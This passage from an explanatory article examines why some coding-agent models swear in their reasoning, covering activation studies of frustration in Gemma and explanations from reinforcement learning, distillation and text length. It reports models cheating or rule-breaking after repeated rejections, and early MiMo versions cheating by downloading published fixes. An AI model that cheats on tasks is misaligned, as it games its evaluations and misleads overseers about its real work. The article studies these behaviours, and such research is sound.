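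Jhaveri and colleagues measured frustration and desperation in Gemma's activations just before each chance to misbehave. A rise of one standard deviation in either measurement was associated with about 30% higher odds of misbehaviour, after adjusting for the number of rejections. The frustration a grader saw in Gemma's wording did not predict misbehaviour. These results favour a functional state, meaning one that affects behaviour, though the measurements could be picking up something else about the conversation that makes cheating more likely.

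The same team had the original Gemma and several retrained versions continue identical conversations. The retrained versions showed less frustration internally and broke fewer rules, so their calmer behaviour didn't depend on having written calmer text earlier. But they also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations. Only two of the five methods reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with frustration.

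Three experiments on the swearing models themselves would help to separate the two readings:

- Researchers could compare steps that follow equally bad test results, some with swearing and some without. If a functional state is at work, its strength in the activations should predict cheating or giving up even where the reasoning is polite.
- In the restart test described earlier, they could count cheating as well as passes when the model continues from a calm version of the same facts. If the calm version removes the later cheating, the words themselves were contributing to it. If the cheating continues and still rises and falls with the internal measurement, a functional state is more likely. Hiding Gemma's replies didn't test this, because it removed the content of the replies along with the tone.
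- They could weaken the frustration pattern directly while leaving the text alone. A change only in the number of swear words would favour the second reading, and a change in what the agent does would favour the first.

Measuring or changing activations requires the model's weights, so outsiders could try all three experiments on Inkling 2 Small only after its weights are public.

None of these results could show whether a model feels anything. A thermostat has an internal state that responds to the temperature and controls the heating, but few people think it feels cold. Jhaveri and colleagues define their version of a functional state so that it doesn't depend on a model's moral status, and a model whose frustration reliably led to cheating would meet that definition whether or not it experienced anything.

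## Explanations from training

The cause of the swearing is unknown. According to TechSpot, Connor Frank of Vals AI says he doesn't fully understand it, but his working theory is that it comes from AI companies now training models on harder tasks. A model working on a long, difficult problem hits more dead ends, and it may then repeat the frustrated language in the human text it learned from.

Developers may also polish a model's messages but not its reasoning. Some models may have learned to swear from other models, and newer models may swear more only because they write more. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

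### Harder and longer tasks

The two companies whose models swear most did a lot of the training Frank describes, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small this way on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these tasks, an automatic grader judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed.

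Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's team, said in a post that the team spent almost half a year after MiMo V2.5 studying how far reinforcement learning could scale (IT之家, *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事*, 2026). She later said V2.6 probably had the largest single reinforcement learning run of any open model (新智元, *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7*, 2026).

Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), states that in each round of training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 in total. Attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and 68% of the tasks were coding. This stage of training cost $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for Flash.

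So the theory fits both companies' models, but hitting dead ends can't be enough to make a model swear. On Terminal-Bench 4, Xiaomi reports a score of 34.9% for V2.6 Pro and only 1.5% for V2.5 Pro. The older model failed almost every time, yet Vals AI found no swearing in its 198 runs on that benchmark. It may have stopped sooner or failed to detect its mistakes. If neither is true, training must have changed how the model responds to a dead end.

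Many models that are good at long coding tasks also hardly ever swear. The next table compares swearing rates with scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, as reported by Xiaomi and Thinking Machines:

| Model | DeepSWE score | Share of runs with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 77.0% | 0.06% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 72.1% | 4.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 71.9% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 0.5% |
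| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 67.9% | 4.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 63.4% | 0.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 0% |

The DeepSeek model scored 77% on this benchmark, which is unlikely without a lot of training on similar tasks, but it swore in only about one run in 1,700. If training on long tasks causes swearing, it must do so only in combination with something else, such as the text a model learned from earlier or how its developer graded its attempts.

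MiMo's swearing might have come from training before reinforcement learning. V2.6 Pro already scored 58.4% on DeepSWE when reinforcement learning began, so about three-quarters of its improvement over V2.5 Pro came earlier. By then, Xiaomi had trained the model on records of agents at work and on a smaller set of example solutions, and the swearing could have come from either.

### Polite messages and unpolished reasoning

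TechSpot writes that swearing under stress is common in the human text models learn from, and that training on human preferences normally removes the habit. But people who rate a model's answers usually see only its messages. A model could therefore learn to be polite to users while its reasoning stays closer to the way people write in private:

1. The model learns to predict human text, which includes programmers swearing at bugs.
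2. The developer rewards messages that people like, so a rude message loses points. Some of the politeness probably spreads to the reasoning, because the same model writes both.
3. The developer then trains the model on tasks with automatic tests. The tests check the finished work, so a "wtf" in the reasoning has no direct effect on the score.
4. After each attempt, the developer adjusts the whole text the model wrote, including the reasoning. The words in a good attempt become more likely and the words in a bad one less likely.

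Because of the last step, training can make swearing more or less common even if no grader looks for it. Xiaomi compares each attempt's score with the average score of the 16 attempts at the same task. If a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0, and four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

Suppose "wtf" appears in four of the 16 attempts. If one of those four passes, the effects cancel out (0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0). If two pass, the total is +1, and training makes the word more likely. If none passes, the total is −1, and training makes it less likely. The real calculation also includes length and the graders' opinions, but it works the same way.

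Swearing would spread if attempts that contain it pass more often than other attempts at the same task. This could happen even if swearing doesn't help, because a model that checks its work often will get more failed checks to swear at, but will probably also pass more often.

Xiaomi rewards this kind of checking directly. On some coding tasks, it multiplies the test result by two other scores, one for code quality and one for working habits, such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of changes. Thinking Machines says that Inkling 2 Small verifies its work without being asked. Swearing may have spread along with checking. This is only a guess, but it would fit MiMo V2.6 Pro's tendency to write "fuck" right after a failed check.

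Training also does little to discourage swearing on the hardest tasks. Xiaomi discards a task's attempts if all 16 fail, because there is then no better attempt to learn from. A model could swear throughout all 16 without becoming less likely to swear again.

Xiaomi doesn't seem to have trained the model to avoid swearing in its reasoning. *MiMo-V2.6* describes penalties for faulty tool calls, garbled text and repetition, but none for tone. The online grader ranks successful attempts on criteria such as whether the code avoids unnecessary changes and follows the project's conventions.

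Xiaomi did train MiMo directly on some reasoning. Early versions of the model sometimes cheated, for example by downloading a published fix instead of working out their own. Xiaomi had MiMo reflect on these cases and rewrite the faulty reasoning, keeping the original mistake recognizable and making the correction explicit. These rewrites could teach a model to react openly to its own mistakes, but there is no evidence that they contained swearing.

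This explanation correctly predicts that models would swear mostly in their reasoning. It doesn't explain why the swearing began in July, because older models had private reasoning too. Something else must have changed, such as the amount of training on automatic tests. A long period of such training could gradually remove politeness that had spread to the reasoning only by accident.

### Why some models' reasoning is tidy

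Researchers disagree about how much reasoning changes when developers reward only results. The reasoning of Anthropic's models is mostly tidy English prose, while that of OpenAI's o3 contains strange, repeated words. Some researchers think rewarding only results tends to make reasoning less like ordinary English. They suspect tidy reasoning is a sign that the developer trained on it, whether deliberately or by accident.

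DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence for this view. It learned to reason almost entirely from rewards for correct answers, and its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language. Anthropic accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training, which could have made the reasoning tidier.

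Other researchers think the result depends mostly on a model's starting point and the details of its training. They point out that models from many companies reason in fairly ordinary English and o3 is unusual. Training on reasoning doesn't always make it tidier. OpenAI included examples of reasoning in o3's safety training, and the model's strange repetition seems to have become worse afterwards.

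The dispute suggests two reasons why most models don't swear. If the first group is right, the clean models may be the ones whose developers trained on their reasoning, and MiMo and Inkling 2 Small may swear because their developers didn't. If the second group is right, a small difference in the example text could determine whether a model swears. The Llama experiment, in which about 2,000 profane answers made a small model swear freely, makes this plausible.

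Swearing also differs from the drift that worries the first group. "FUCK" after a failed test is English used in the ordinary way, so it looks more like a human habit that remained after training than a private language that developed during it.

### Inheritance from other models

Ember-1 could have inherited its swearing from Kimi K3, which also swears and which Fireworks used to make Ember-1. Inheritance can't explain why Ember-1 swears more than Kimi K3, if the gap is real and not a result of the two models attempting different tasks.

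Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) describes the extra training. The company ran more than 50 training experiments on tasks that included mathematics, conversation, search and software engineering. It wanted to remove unnecessary reasoning but keep self-reflection, such as revisiting an assumption or tracing a bad result back to an earlier decision. The new model's reasoning was 35% to 50% shorter, and the model used less reasoning on attempts that were going to fail.

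Training that removes filler but keeps the model's reactions to its mistakes could make swearing more concentrated, because those reactions would make up more of the remaining text. But removing text can't by itself make swearing appear in more runs, so the training would also have had to change how Ember-1 reacts.

Shorter reasoning may also be blunter. Vals AI quotes notes like "20 data roots → reject → rc71", which Ember-1 wrote on the data-recovery task just before it swore. "FUCK" is a shorter way to register a failure than a polite sentence, but leaving out the reaction would be shorter still, so pressure to be brief doesn't clearly favour swearing.

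Models can also pick up habits from each other without sharing weights, because developers often train one model on text generated by another. For example, Xiaomi made a small model, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo.

K3 was the first of the fourteen models to come out, and its weights are public, so later developers could have trained on its reasoning. There is no direct evidence that Xiaomi or Thinking Machines did. Xiaomi says it used "high-quality synthetic demonstrations" to train some of the models that taught V2.6, but doesn't say which model wrote them.

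Copying K3 wouldn't be enough to explain how often MiMo V2.6 Pro swears, because the share of its runs that contain swearing is about 16 times K3's. A later stage of training would have had to amplify the habit. Both models mostly write "wtf", but the word is so common online that they could easily have learned it separately.

### More text

The simplest explanation is that newer models write more, which gives rare words more chances to appear. Xiaomi's training probably added to this. The company penalized long attempts only when they succeeded, and only on tasks the model passed often enough, because it wanted to leave room for exploration on difficult tasks. The amount of text generally grew as the scores rose.

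If this were the whole explanation, old and new models would swear equally often per page. MiMo V2.5 Pro would then have had less than a 5% chance of never swearing on Terminal-Bench 4 or Code Migration, unless it wrote only about a fifth as much per run as V2.6 Pro. This estimate already allows for repeated attempts at the same tasks.

A gap that large is possible, since Inkling 2 Small wrote four times as much as its predecessor. But extra text doesn't explain the swearing by Ember-1, which Fireworks trained to write less than K3, or why V2.6 Pro so often swears early in a run, before it has written much.

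More text is therefore probably part of the explanation, at least for Inkling 2 Small, but not all of it.

### Tests that would decide between them

Xiaomi could learn the most by counting swear words on the same tasks at each stage of V2.6 Pro's training. If the model already swore before reinforcement learning, the likely source is the text it learned from. If swearing rose steadily during reinforcement learning, the rewards probably encouraged it.

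Xiaomi may not need to run new experiments. Its technical report charts 30 rounds of training, which would have produced about 750,000 attempts. If Xiaomi kept them, it could search the text to see how the rate of swearing changed. It could also check whether attempts with swearing passed more often than other attempts at the same task, since the rewards would have spread the habit only if they did.

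Outsiders could run a smaller version of this test, because Xiaomi has released the 9B model, about 7,000 training tasks and the software for reinforcement learning. They could first compare Xiaomi's model with the original Qwen3.5-9B. If only Xiaomi's model swears, it probably learned to swear from MiMo's text. They could then train it further and see whether the swearing increases. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since Xiaomi may have removed swearing from the text, or a small model may not behave like a large one.

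Researchers can also compare the older and newer MiMo models directly. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows separate collections for V2.5 and V2.6. A researcher could run both versions on the same tasks and count English and Chinese swear words per million characters. Equal rates would support the "more text" explanation.

A stricter test would restart both versions many times from the same point in a V2.6 Pro run, just after a failed check and before any swearing, and let each write the same number of tokens. If only V2.6 Pro swore, neither task difficulty nor the amount of text could explain the difference.

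SWE-2, a model from Cognition, is a useful comparison for Ember-1. According to the Korean forum post *Ember-1* (2026), Cognition also started from K3 but used reinforcement learning focused on coding. If SWE-2 swears more than K3 on the same tasks, training on coding becomes a more likely cause. If only Ember-1 does, the training for shorter reasoning is the more likely cause. Researchers can make this comparison only if Cognition lets them read SWE-2's full reasoning.
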